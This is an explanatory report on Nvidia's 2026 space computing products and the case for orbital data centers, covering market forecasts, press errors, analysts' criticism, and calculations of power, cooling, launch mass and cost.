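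The World Economic Forum's $1.8 trillion forecast has no separate item for orbital data centers. The Forum named them as an example of what cheaper access to space might allow in its most optimistic scenario, in which the total reaches $2.3 trillion, but it saw only a limited chance of reaching that total. The forecast therefore can't support or refute an estimate of Nvidia's sales to orbital data centers.

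Writers also mix this forecast with other counts. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, said the space economy reached a record $613 billion in 2024 and then cited McKinsey's forecast of $1.8 trillion for 2035. But McKinsey's forecast starts from $630 billion in 2023. A record in 2024 can't be lower than the previous year's total, so the Brookings and McKinsey figures must come from different counts, and the growth from $613 billion to $1.8 trillion has no clear meaning.

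### The $110.2 billion forecast

AllMind AI's *Nvidia Stock Is Poised to Rocket From the Booming Space Economy*, a machine-written summary of an investment column with the same title, listed a $110.2 billion market for AI in space by 2035 among Nvidia's long-term growth drivers, alongside the $1.8 trillion figure. The smaller market seems closer to Nvidia's business.

This forecast comes from Precedence Research, a company that sells market reports, and covers "AI in space exploration". According to Exterra JSC's *Strong Growth Predicted for the AI in Space Exploration Market*, which relayed the findings, software was the largest segment in 2025, with 46.8% of the market. Mission planning and optimization was the largest application, and Precedence expected robotics and planetary exploration to grow fastest. Its examples include spacecraft that navigate by themselves and an Indian lunar mission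 that used AI to observe terrain, both of which differ from a data center that answers chatbot queries from orbit.

Precedence estimated the market at $8.24 billion in 2026 and assumed growth of 33.4% a year for the next nine years:

$8.24 billion × 1.334⁹ = $110.2 billion

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed growth rate because the growth compounds. Fortune Business Insights' *AI in Space Operation Market Size, Share & Industry Analysis* assumed 22.9% a year for a similar market. At that rate, Precedence's starting figure would grow to about $53 billion, less than half of Precedence's forecast.

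Other firms' forecasts vary even more. The table also includes Stratistics MRC's *AI in Space Technology Market Forecasts to 2034* (2026), GlobeNewswire's *Ai In Space Exploration Market Outlook 2025-2034* (2025) and The Business Research Company's *The AI in Space Exploration Market is projected to grow* (2026).

| Source | Market | Annual growth | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence Research | AI in space exploration | 33.4% | $110.2 billion in 2035 |
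| Stratistics MRC | AI in space technology | 33.4% | $82.7 billion in 2034 |
| GlobeNewswire | AI in space exploration | 27.1% | $57.9 billion in 2034 |
| The Business Research Company | AI in space exploration | 31.8% | $23.5 billion in 2030 |
| Fortune Business Insights | AI in space operation | 22.9% | $15.1 billion in 2034 |

The highest forecast for 2034 is more than five times the lowest. The firms define the market differently, which may explain part of the gap. Even for 2025, Precedence put the market at $6.18 billion and Fortune Business Insights put it at $2.36 billion.

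The Stratistics MRC forecast is in effect the same as Precedence's, so it does not provide independent support. Both start at $8.24 billion in 2026 and use the same growth rate. One more year of that growth would bring Stratistics MRC's 2034 figure to $110.3 billion.

### Comparison with Nvidia's revenue

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is more than Precedence forecasts for the AI-in-space market in all of 2035. At that pace, Nvidia's revenue equals the size of this year's market, $8.24 billion, every six and a half days.

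Four such quarters would come to $463 billion. Even if Nvidia collected every dollar of the $110.2 billion, including money that customers spend on other companies' software, it would add 24% to that. A less generous estimate removes the 46.8% that goes to software, gives Nvidia a third of the rest, and assumes that half of those sales replace sales on the ground:

$110.2 billion × 0.532 × 1/3 × 1/2 = $9.8 billion

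That would be 2.1% of Nvidia's current annual pace, and it is nine years away. The one-third and one-half are assumptions, and doubling both gives 8.4%.

In the April column, Duprey acknowledged that space made up "well under 1%" of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in fiscal 2026 and presented it as an expansion of the company's main business. The column also recommended the shares for two reasons unrelated to orbit, their price of about 16 times expected earnings and Nvidia's $96.6 billion of free cash flow.

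AllMind AI offered a more defensible version of the argument, comparing Nvidia's space work to a call option. A call option is the right to buy something later at a fixed price. It costs little and pays off only if the thing becomes valuable. Nvidia can adapt chips it already makes and leave the satellites and rockets to others, so it risks little by being ready. But an option's value depends on the likelihood and size of the payoff, and neither columnist's forecast measures these for orbital data centers.

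Edge computing alone would almost certainly not produce a large payoff. One percent of Nvidia's current annualized revenue is $4.6 billion. At an assumed price of $2,000 per Jetson module, Nvidia would have to sell 2.3 million modules a year to bring in that much. With four modules per satellite, as in Kepler's network, that would take about 580,000 new satellites every year. Space would matter to Nvidia's shareholders only if companies built orbital data centers on a very large scale.

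## How the press and the industry described the plan

Most of the twelve reports compared here presented Nvidia's March announcement as news about data centers in orbit, although the space products Nvidia was already selling were for edge computing. The reports were hand-picked, mostly from trade publications, so the counts do not show how the press as a whole covered the announcement.

### What reporters put first

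Nine of the twelve articles led with orbital data centers. Moss's *Nvidia unveils Space-1 Vera Rubin for orbital data centers*, on the trade site DatacenterDynamics, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026) both put them in the headline beside the 25-fold performance figure. *Nvidia Unveils New Hardware to Unlock Orbital Data Centers*, in the space-industry publication Payload, began by suggesting that they "may be just over the horizon." Slashdot's *Nvidia Announces Vera Rubin Space-1 Chip System For Orbital AI Data Centers*, which relayed a CNBC story, also opened with them. Network World said Nvidia was moving from chips on isolated satellites to larger plans. SiliconANGLE mentioned satellites and data centers together and immediately added that Nvidia had shared little information.

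Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Plans Space-Optimized Vera Rubin Module* (2026) and Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) stayed close to Nvidia's own list of uses: orbital data centers, geographic data analysis, and autonomous spacecraft. Only The Jerusalem Post focused mainly on edge computing, describing satellites that could filter images, track weather, and spot anomalies without waiting for instructions from Earth.

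Three reports used the shortage of electricity to explain why anyone would want computers in orbit, though no report led with relief for power grids. In TechRepublic, Shein (2026) raised the strain on Earth's energy resources in the second sentence of *Nvidia Launches Space-Ready AI Platforms for Orbital Data Centers*. Bisnow, which covers commercial property, wrote that the promise of free, uninterrupted solar power was driving the largest technology companies toward orbit. The Jerusalem Post mentioned rising electricity demand as background. Nvidia's press release had not made this argument. The reporters took it from the wider debate about Google, SpaceX and Starcloud, and a reader could easily have concluded that Nvidia had proposed orbit as the answer to the power shortage.

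None of the twelve opened with doubts either, though doubts appeared early in several. Advanced Television's *Nvidia unveils orbital chip/computer for AI and data* (2026) followed its description of the product with Huang's admission that engineers still had to work out the cooling. Payload called cooling "at least one big hurdle" and mentioned it at the end. Shein devoted a section to the doubts, writing that an operator would need thousands of satellites to match one data center on Earth, would have to protect them from radiation and debris, and could not replace old GPUs. Shein also quoted Huang's February remark that the economics were poor.

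The two kinds of computing are easily confused, as in Payload's explanation of why the news mattered. Its headline was about orbital data centers, but its reasons came mostly from edge computing. Payload said that satellites collect huge amounts of data, and that processing it on board would speed up decisions and free up computing capacity on the ground. The point about ground capacity is true for satellite data, but it does not apply to a data center that runs chatbots.

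### Errors in the reports

Several reports gave details that Nvidia's press release does not support.

| Statement | Where it appeared | What the release supports |
|---|---|---|
| Six companies are understood to have already deployed the platform | Tom's Hardware | The six use Nvidia platforms of some kind, and the Space-1 module was not yet available |
| The same six companies will use the Space-1 module | Moss | Only Aetherflux mentioned the module |
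| The module includes IGX Thor and Jetson Orin | Slashdot, quoting CNBC, and Shein | These are three separate products |
| The module has up to 25 times the AI compute of an H100 | Tom's Hardware and Payload | The figure compares one Rubin GPU with one H100 |

Tom's Hardware contradicted its own claim about deployment when it correctly reported, at the end of its article, that the Space-1 module had no release date. Payload covered this better, reporting that the six companies used Nvidia technology and that the module was not yet commercially available.

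CNBC wrote that the module "includes the IGX Thor and Jetson Orin", which are in fact separate products, and Shein's article used nearly the same words. The mistake probably began with the first bullet point of the Nvidia release, which names all three products in a single list, and it may have passed from one report to the next. Via Satellite correctly introduced the two smaller products with the word "separately".

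Satellite companies were already flying Jetson Orin, so a reader who mistook it for part of the Space-1 module could reasonably conclude that the module was in orbit and on sale. The errors about deployment and customers also made the plan look further along than it was. If the module contains four Rubin GPUs, as the image at Huang's keynote suggested, mistakenly applying the 25-fold figure for a single GPU to the whole module could understate its performance.

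Shein also attributed the line "Space computing, the final frontier, has arrived" to the keynote, while Payload said it came from a statement. Huang had introduced the subject on stage by promising to spend very little time on it, so attributing the slogan to his speech made the speech seem more enthusiastic.

### The Gartner report

The sharpest criticism came from Bill Ray, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner. In a report published in February 2026, a month before Nvidia's announcement, Ray wrote that the rush to build data centers in orbit had reached "peak insanity". The report therefore did not assess the Space-1 module, but Network World included both Ray's criticism and Nvidia's defense in its article on the launch.

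heise online's *Peak insanity*, a German technology site's account of the report, gives Ray's conclusion in blunt terms. Orbital data centers are not economically viable, cannot perform as well as those on the ground, and compare badly with large liquid-cooled sites that run on grid and nuclear power. Companies working on them are wasting time as well as money.

Ray's first argument is that sending data from Earth to orbit, processing it there and returning the result is "not feasible" because the links are too slow. This is a strong argument against training in orbit on large collections of data from Earth, but a much weaker one against text inference. At an illustrative speed of 1 gigabit per second, sending up one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data would take about 93 days. A thousand-word chatbot answer is only about 6 kilobytes, so the same link could carry roughly 20,000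 of them every second.

Ray thought launch cost was the obstacle most likely to change. He advised companies worried about missing out to watch the price of sending payloads to space, since only a large fall would suggest he had been partly wrong. He wrote that the other problems would remain even then.

One problem is temperature. Without air to cool the chips, a satellite has to use methods that Ray considered slower and less efficient, such as ammonia cooling. The ammonia is pumped through pipes and only carries heat from the equipment to the radiators, as on the International Space Station. Ray and Huang agree about the physics but disagree about whether engineers can solve the problem at a reasonable weight and cost.

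Ray also argued that repairing such complex machines would require trained engineers in orbit, a capability that does not exist. An operator could instead plan to leave broken chips alone. If 5% of the working GPUs failed each year, 77% would still work after five years. Average capacity over the period would be about 88%, which would raise the cost of each calculation by roughly 13%, an expense the operator could budget for. A broken pump or a leaking radiator would be more serious because it could disable a whole satellite.

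Ray also warned that if the bubble lasted too long, companies focused on orbit might not build enough data centers on the ground. He pointed to other places they could build, including under water, as Microsoft has done, and in the Arctic, Iceland and the deserts of Saudi Arabia, where approval can be easier.

There was little sign of this in spending or fundraising. In February, Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that technology companies were on course to spend more than $5 trillion on data centers on Earth by the end of the decade. According to The Innovator, Starcloud had raised $200 million in total, about 0.004% of that sum. SpaceX's plans are far larger and would better test Ray's warning if the company carried them out.

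Ray did expect the work to produce useful advances in communication between satellites, in cooling, and in spreading a computing job across several spacecraft. He also thought politics might push the projects ahead "regardless of viability".

### How far Gartner and Nvidia disagree

Nvidia's Chen Su answered Ray's criticism by saying that customers were currently using the company's chips in space for edge computing. Ray had already said he expected computers in space to process only data collected there for the foreseeable future, such as data from Earth observation satellites, so the two agree about what the technology is useful for now.

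Part of the remaining dispute is over the term "orbital data center". Nvidia's product page defined it broadly enough to include satellites that analyze their own data, a use Ray considers sensible. DatacenterDynamics' *Orbital data centers?* asked in its full headline whether these were "just distributed LEO compute", meaning computers spread across satellites in low Earth orbit.

The real disagreement was about work sent up from Earth. Huang said at GTC that Nvidia would build data centers in space, while Ray thought companies should not try. Su showed in reply that Nvidia had customers in orbit, but did not address this disagreement or give figures for launch, cooling or repair that could answer Ray's case against a general-purpose data center.

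Other industry analysts were less hostile than Ray but not much more optimistic about the near future. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data center operators, reviewed Google's proposal in December 2025 and thought it could work in theory and might even compete on cost, but only if many factors went in its favor. One concern was size, because tens of thousands of GPUs would need many thousands of square meters of solar panels. In *Orbital data centres can complement terrestrial data centres*, Rousseau and Sherrington of the consultancy Analysys Mason expected orbital data centers to play an important role but not to replace those on the ground "anytime soon". Both firms have commercial interests in the subject, since Uptime Institute's clients run data centers on the ground and Analysys Mason sells a forecast of the market for cloud computing in space.

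IBM's *One giant leap for AI* contrasted Ray's "peak insanity" charge with the work of engineers who were "chipping away at the challenges". It also cited a forecast by Gartner, Ray's firm, that global electricity demand from data centers would double by 2030. Gartner therefore accepts the problem that supporters of orbital data centers want to solve, but Ray objects to their solution.

### Forecasts by Musk, Bezos and Altman

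Elon Musk gave the earliest date, saying in January 2026 that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing in two years, or three at the latest. Goldman reported the claim more loosely in February, writing that Musk thought the economics and engineering could work within a few years. *AI is running out of power* (Goldman, 2026), a second article published the same day, had a headline saying that space would not be an escape hatch "for decades".

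Musk had more to gain from an early date than anyone else. In the three weeks before Goldman's articles, SpaceX had asked the US communications regulator to approve a network of a million computing satellites, and Musk had announced plans to merge SpaceX with xAI. By July SpaceX had staked most of its future value on orbital data centers, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). A forecast that orbit will soon be the cheapest place for data centers supports SpaceX's share price, and building them there would make SpaceX a very large new customer for its own rockets. SpaceX was more cautious about timing in its application to the regulator, where it argued, according to The Jerusalem Post, that facilities in space would "ultimately" beat those on the ground on cost and efficiency.

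Jeff Bezos predicted in October 2025 that orbital data centers of a gigawatt or more were 10 to 20 years away, as Tom's Hardware recalled in its report on the Space-1 module. Bezos founded Blue Origin, which would gain from launching the satellites. A distant date suits Amazon, which he also founded, because its cloud business has invested heavily in data centers on the ground. Blue Origin still filed plans for its own computing constellation, Project Sunrise, on March 19, three days after Nvidia's announcement. New Space Economy discussed the project in its analysis of the Nvidia news.

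Tom's Hardware also reported that Bezos saw the "simplified cooling environment of space" as an advantage. This is hard to reconcile with Huang's keynote, where he had just described cooling as a problem Nvidia's engineers had yet to solve.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the idea "ridiculous" for now. OpenAI depends on large data centers on the ground and competes with xAI, so Altman had reason to play down a plan that would favor a rival with its own rockets. But his view of present conditions is close to Huang's admission that the economics were poor.

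Musk and Bezos were also predicting different things, cost parity for Musk and size for Bezos. SpaceX's million satellites would together generate 120 gigawatts, according to Ars Technica, which is 120 kilowatts each. At that size, a one-gigawatt data center would take about 8,300 satellites. Orbit could in principle become cheaper before anyone had launched that many, so both forecasts could come true. Musk's deadline falls between January 2028 and January 2029, and Bezos's between 2035 and 2045.

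### Coverage by December 2026

Later in the year, more reporters focused on whether orbital data centers would work. Via Satellite had covered the March launch as a straightforward product announcement. In June it published *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (Wainscott-Sargent, 2026), in which experts debated whether computing in space was a new market or "another hype cycle". The format may partly explain this change, since a long feature has more room for doubt than a report on launch day.

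In November, *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) linked computing in orbit to voters' opposition to data centers on the ground. But the examples in its summary were small computers onboard satellites that could find crop problems for farmers and threats for defense agencies. These are examples of edge computing, which would not reduce the need for new data centers on the ground.

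Nvidia's announcement of Kyber Galaxy on December 1 is a closer comparison with March because it was also news of a product. Three of six reports on it included doubts in the headline, summary or opening paragraphs. The summary of *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data centers* (Dent, 2026) began with experts' doubts about Musk's plans. The headline of GeekRadar's *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) ended with a warning that the heat "still has to go somewhere". Tangermann wrote that the plan "may or may not work" and that nobody knew whether it made financial sense.

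The other three reports led with the hardware: EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX's 2027 Launch* (2026), TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) and Udinmwen's *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (2026). None of the twelve March reports had led with doubts, so the tone seems to have become more skeptical. But there were few reports, and the publications were mostly different in the two months, so the change could also be due to which reports were selected. Musk's involvement probably mattered too, because Dent and Tangermann aimed much of their skepticism at his promises.

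Nvidia had more to tell reporters about cooling by then. Tangermann reported that the new system would use liquid-cooling loops and radiators that unfold in space. In February, Huang had ruled out liquid cooling in orbit, so Nvidia had changed its approach in nine months. Tangermann was still unsure how well the design would perform.

Some of the December reports also contained errors. EconoTimes reported that the system had 32 Vera processors, while GeekRadar reported 36. The correct number is almost certainly 36, because Nvidia pairs each Vera processor with two Rubin GPUs and the system has 72 GPUs. GeekRadar wrote that Nvidia was "aiming" to make the system a third as heavy as the version on the ground, but TechSpot presented that target in its headline as something Nvidia had already achieved.

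## Whether constant sunlight in orbit can meet AI's demand for electricity

Companies that want to operate data centers in orbit, as well as investors and reporters, have said that constant sunlight could supply electricity that power grids on Earth cannot. Nvidia did not make this argument in its March release.

The idea that constant sunlight in orbit could meet AI's demand for electricity was circulating before the announcement. In a 2025 blog post on Starcloud, Nvidia repeated the startup's claim that orbit offers "nearly infinite solar power" and makes batteries unnecessary. In February, MarketWatch's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the latest tech CEO to cheer the potential* reported Huang's remark about energy in space beside a link to an article on how space could solve one of AI's biggest challenges. The day after the March announcement, Malay Mail's *Nvidia wants to put AI data centres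 in orbit* (2026) included "power them with sunlight" in its headline, and Gülen (2026) linked the new module to strained grids and rising electricity costs. Writing about SpaceX's share offering in the newsletter *Dystopic*, Struhsaker put the price of power in orbit at one cent per kilowatt-hour.

Nvidia adopted the argument in December, when it wrote in its release on Kyber Galaxy that orbital data centers can use "abundant solar power and radiative cooling" to take on inference work from Earth. The release presented cooling as an advantage, though Huang had described it as the hard part in February and March.

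### How much more sunlight a satellite gets

Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the sun receives about 1,361 watts. Manufacturers rate solar panels on Earth in sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter, which a panel gets only around noon on a clear day. Because of night, clouds and low sun, a large American solar farm averages roughly a quarter of its rated output. If a satellite is in sunlight 95% of the time, the same panel in orbit yields about:

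(1,361 × 0.95) ÷ (1,000 × 0.25) = 5.2 times as much

In cloudy northern Europe, where the average is nearer a tenth of the rating, the ratio is about 13.

The 95% figure depends on the orbit. In *Orbital Data Centers: Spacecraft Constraints and Economic Viability* (2026), Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated that a satellite in an ordinary orbit 550 kilometers up can spend 36 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow. To keep running in the shadow, it needs batteries and extra solar panels to charge them. According to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), batteries for a 35-minute shadow would weigh 4.9 to 9.7 metric tons for each megawatt of computing.

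Designers therefore prefer a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night. The pull of the Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of a satellite's orbit. At the right height and tilt, the plane turns exactly once a year, so the sun always stays on the same side of the orbit.

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin, Alansari and colleagues, 2025) describes the sunlight in a dawn-dusk orbit as continuous. That is strictly true only above about 1,400 kilometers, where radiation is stronger. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite in such an orbit at 600 kilometers passes through the Earth's shadow during about three months of the year. The standard formula in Turyshev's paper gives up to 21 minutes of darkness per circuit. To get through these dark periods, an operator could carry 3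 to 6 tons of batteries per megawatt or run the computers more slowly.

Bargatin and colleagues also explain that a company could collect solar power in orbit and beam it to Earth, but putting the computers in orbit and sending data down is safer and wastes far less energy.

A solar panel produces five times as much electricity in orbit as it does on the ground. But panels and land are cheap on the ground, so a company can install five panels there instead of one in orbit and buy batteries for the night, without having to launch any of it.

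### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Nvidia's blog post on Starcloud called deep space an "infinite heat sink", but a radiator can send heat there only at the rate that the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives:

heat shed = e × σ × A × T⁴

Here A is the radiator's area, T is its temperature in kelvins, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The factor e is 1 for a perfect radiator with a clear view of space. Turyshev allowed 0.90 for the surface and 0.85 for the view, which multiply to 0.765. A radiator at 350 kelvins (77 °C) then sheds:

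0.765 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 350⁴ = 651 watts per square meter

Radiating one megawatt of heat takes about 1,540 square meters of radiator. Radiators near the Earth also absorb some sunlight and some heat from the planet, so Turyshev subtracted 150 watts per square meter.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square meter | Area for 1 megawatt | Area after absorbed heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 351 W | 2,850 m² | 4,970 m² |
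| 350 K (77 °C) | 651 W | 1,540 m² | 2,000 m² |

A radiator 50 degrees hotter can be less than half the size. But the chips must be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow into it, which limits how hot the radiator can run. Elon Musk wrote in January that GPUs are designed to run at 370 kelvins (97 °C). In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) used that figure for the radiator itself and calculated that 40 kilowatts would need only 38 square meters, counting both sides of the panel. That is about 940 square meters per megawatt. The result is a lower limit because van Berkel ignored absorbed heat and imperfect surfaces and assumed no temperature drop between chip and radiator.

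Analysts working from the same physics disagree about how hard it is to cool data centers in orbit. Lux Research's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Future of AI Infrastructure?* calls heat a fundamental constraint, since removing a megawatt of it takes thousands of square meters of radiator and removing a gigawatt takes square kilometers. Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, found cooling "surprisingly manageable" and possibly cheaper than on Earth.

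Launch cost explains much of the difference. Turyshev's radiators weigh 12.5 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing. At the list price of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, about $3,360 per kilogram, launching them would cost $42,000 per kilowatt. At $250 per kilogram, it would cost about $3,100. Van Berkel's figures for cooling systems on the ground come to between $5,000 and $10,000 per kilowatt, so radiators could be cheaper if launch prices fell that far and the radiators were not expensive to build.

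*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) reports measurements from BUPT-1, a working Chinese research satellite that carries ordinary commercial computers. Heat and available energy varied over time and limited how much computing capacity was usable. A long AI job on such a satellite has to tolerate interruptions whenever the hardware gets too hot.

### Turyshev's calculation for one megawatt

Turyshev calculated what a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would need to deliver one megawatt to its computers. He added 25% for pumps, communications and electrical losses on board, for a total of 1.25 megawatts. At 300 watts per square meter, the solar panels would have to cover 4,170 square meters. Losses in conversion and storage raise that to about 4,800, and allowing 15% for the panels' weakening with age raises it to 5,640, slightly more than an American football field. Shedding 1.25 megawatts of heat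 at 350 kelvins would take another 2,500 square meters of radiator.

| Part of the satellite | Area | Mass per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 5,640 m² | 16.9 kg |
| Radiators | 2,500 m² | 12.5 kg |
| Batteries | | 0 |
| Structure, propulsion, shielding, communications, computer housing | | 5–30 kg |
| Total | | 34–59 kg |

The figure of zero for batteries is optimistic given the three-month shadow season, and the range for the last group may be optimistic too. Turyshev itemized the parts for a 100-kilowatt satellite, the size closest to SpaceX's plans, and they came to between 7 and 40 kilograms per kilowatt. His worked example, a cluster of 20 such satellites plus four more to handle communication with the ground, comes to about 49 kilograms per kilowatt.

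Nvidia announced in December that it aims to make Kyber Galaxy a third as heavy as the same system on the ground, but GeekRadar pointed out that radiators, solar power and data links would determine what it could do in orbit. In Turyshev's one-megawatt design, housing the computers and carrying heat away from them accounts for only 3 to 12 kilograms per kilowatt, and a lighter enclosure would not change the panels or radiators.

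Turyshev then compared this mass with the non-compute cost of a data center on the ground, which he put at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. He left out the chips because an operator has to buy them in either place. For orbit to compete:

(launch cost + building cost, $/kg) × mass per kilowatt ≤ non-compute cost on the ground, $/kW

At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, this leaves between $250 and $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite. The Falcon 9 list price per kilogram is 3.4 to 13.5 times that amount and covers only the launch. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links or operations reduces the budget by another $25 per kilogram.

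Failures raise the cost further. If satellites fail at a rate of 10% a year, each unit of computing delivered over five years costs 27% more, and at 20% a year it costs 58% more. Chips in orbit also fall behind newer ones on the ground. In Turyshev's example, chips improve by 20% a year, which combined with the lower failure rate brings the cost increase to 93%. Chips in a data center on the ground also become outdated, but their owner can replace them without replacing the power supply and cooling.

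Turyshev calculated from US government-funded projections that American data centers would draw 17 to 46 gigawatts more on average in 2028 than in 2023. Meeting that increase from orbit would take 170,000 to 461,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, estimated that a Falcon 9 could carry four at a time and that the job would need almost 9,000 launches over five years. At four per launch, however, even 170,000 satellites would need 42,500 launches, so Tomaswick probably reported the one-year figure as the five-year total.

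SpaceX launched 12 to 16 Falcon 9s a month in 2025, according to van Berkel. Launching 42,500 in five years would require about 700 a month. Starship, the much larger rocket SpaceX is developing, would need about 4,250 flights, or more than two a day, if each carried 200 tons. Orbit therefore has plenty of sunlight for AI, but rockets could not carry enough panels and radiators there within five years.

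### Lighter designs

This result depends heavily on mass per kilowatt, and the more hopeful calculations mostly start from a lower figure. Musk has spoken of 100 kilowatts per ton, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At that mass, launching a million tons of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually, compared with 25 gigawatts at Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a design that would weigh 8.9 kilograms per kilowatt, slightly better than Musk's figure. It spreads the chips across about 16,600 small panels, each of which produces one kilowatt and has its own solar cells and radiator. The heat travels only a short distance, so the satellite needs no central cooling plant. The arrays would be about 2.2 kilometers long when rolled out.

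Much of the saving comes from lighter materials. The solar layer weighs 0.52 kilograms per square meter, while Turyshev's assumptions imply about 3 for a complete array with its supports and wiring. The radiators weigh 2.4 kilograms per square meter, compared with his figure of 5. The design also allows only 5% of the satellite's mass for communications and control.

Satellites already in production fall between the two. Van Berkel's figures for SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites work out to 20 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power for both the V2 mini and the newer V3. These figures are estimates based on panel area, and van Berkel suspected the true output was lower because the V2 mini's radiators look too small for the estimated power.

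The last column shows how much each estimate leaves for building and launching the satellite if the non-compute cost on the ground is $20,000 per kilowatt, a middle value from Turyshev's range.

| Estimate | Mass per kilowatt | Allowance per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated panels | 8.9 kg | $2,250 |
| Musk | 10 kg | $2,000 |
| Starlink V3, from van Berkel's figures | 20 kg | $1,000 |
| Turyshev's example cluster | 49 kg | $410 |

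Even the lightest design would be too expensive to launch on a Falcon 9 under that benchmark. But it would remain viable at a launch price per kilogram more than five times as high as the limit for Turyshev's cluster. Engineers have not yet shown in orbit which mass is realistic for a satellite full of AI chips.

### Sending data to the ground

An orbital data center serving people on Earth also has to exchange data with them. Laser links from satellites have reached 200 gigabits per second in demonstrations, but only while a ground station is in view under a clear sky. Turyshev assumed that a satellite can see a station 20% of the time, that at least one of four stations is free of cloud 94% of the time, and that the link loses 30% to errors and reconnecting:

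200 × 0.20 × 0.94 × 0.70 = about 26 gigabits per second on average

A one-megawatt satellite running at 80% of capacity could then exchange 14.8 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. With the same link, a ten-megawatt satellite could exchange only a tenth as much per kilowatt-hour.

This limit rules out work that constantly reads from large stores of data on Earth, but not a chatbot. At 6 kilobytes and an assumed 0.3 watt-hours per answer, a chatbot produces about 20 megabytes of text per kilowatt-hour, around one-thousandth of the limit. The gaps between ground stations would be a bigger problem, because users will not wait for the satellite to come back into view. The operator would need to relay the data through other satellites, and Turyshev considers the option of buying this as a service.

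Turyshev concluded that the first kinds of computing to make sense in orbit are edge computing and computing added to a communications network that already pays for its satellites and links, as at Kepler. General computing for users on Earth has neither advantage. He thought it could work only for a narrow set of jobs that need a lot of calculation and little data, such as large simulations and rendering. Van Berkel was more hopeful about inference, which he considered feasible in low orbit, but he thought training the largest models there was unlikely to compete because the links between satellites are too slow.

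### What free electricity is worth

A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Van Berkel estimated that building one costs $35 billion to $60 billion, including its computers. The table compares the electricity bill with that cost.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly bill | Share of construction cost | Bill over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $438 million | 0.7–1.3% | $2.2 billion |
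| 10 cents | $876 million | 1.5–2.5% | $4.4 billion |

Satellites in low orbit are usually designed to last five years. If electricity in orbit were free, the operator would save between a twenty-seventh and about an eighth of the construction cost over that time.

Launching enough solar panels for a gigawatt on Falcon 9s would cost $57 billion at Turyshev's 16.9 kilograms per kilowatt, nearly as much as van Berkel's upper estimate for the entire site on the ground. Sunlight is free, but to match the cost of five years of grid power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an operator would have to build and launch the panels for about $260 per kilogram, or $130 if grid power cost 5 cents.

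Parrack and Moorhouse reached a similar threshold by a different method. They found that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth if launch cost roughly $250 per kilogram, and less than every source on Earth if launch cost around $50. They put the present launch cost at about $1,500 per kilogram, less than half the Falcon 9 list price. The two thresholds agree only roughly, since off-grid power usually costs more than grid power and theirs covers launch alone.

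Over five years, one cent per kilowatt-hour comes to $438 per kilowatt, or $26 to make and launch each kilogram of Turyshev's panels. Starcloud's plans are based on a launch cost of around $30 per kilogram, according to Lux Research, about one-hundredth of the Falcon 9 price. With solar layers as light as those in the integrated design, the amount available would rise to about $290 per kilogram. One-cent power therefore needs either extremely cheap rockets or panels that nobody has yet flown at this scale.

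A better argument for orbit is that new data centers on Earth can wait years for a grid connection, and they earn nothing without power. If a one-gigawatt site took in an assumed $10 billion a year, opening a year sooner would bring in more than eleven times its annual electricity bill at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator might reasonably accept more expensive computing in orbit if it came sooner.

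But a company in a hurry can also pay more for power on the ground. If generating its own electricity cost 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, twice the higher price in the table, the yearly bill would be $1.75 billion, still no more than 5% of the construction cost. Parrack and Moorhouse report that xAI installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in Memphis to avoid waiting for the grid, and that OpenAI and Oracle ordered large turbines for sites in Texas. Turbine makers have backlogs of several years, though they can expand production. Parrack and Moorhouse do not expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030, so orbit offers little help to a company that needs power sooner.

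## Cost models that compare orbit with the ground

Electricity is a small part of what a data center costs, so free sunlight alone cannot make orbit cheaper than the ground. Banks, consultancies and researchers have modeled the total cost of both. Their estimates for a data center in orbit today range from 1.5 to 6 times the cost on the ground. They also disagree about whether and when orbit will reach cost parity, the point at which the same computing costs no more there than on the ground. Some expect it around 2030, and others around 2040 or not at all.

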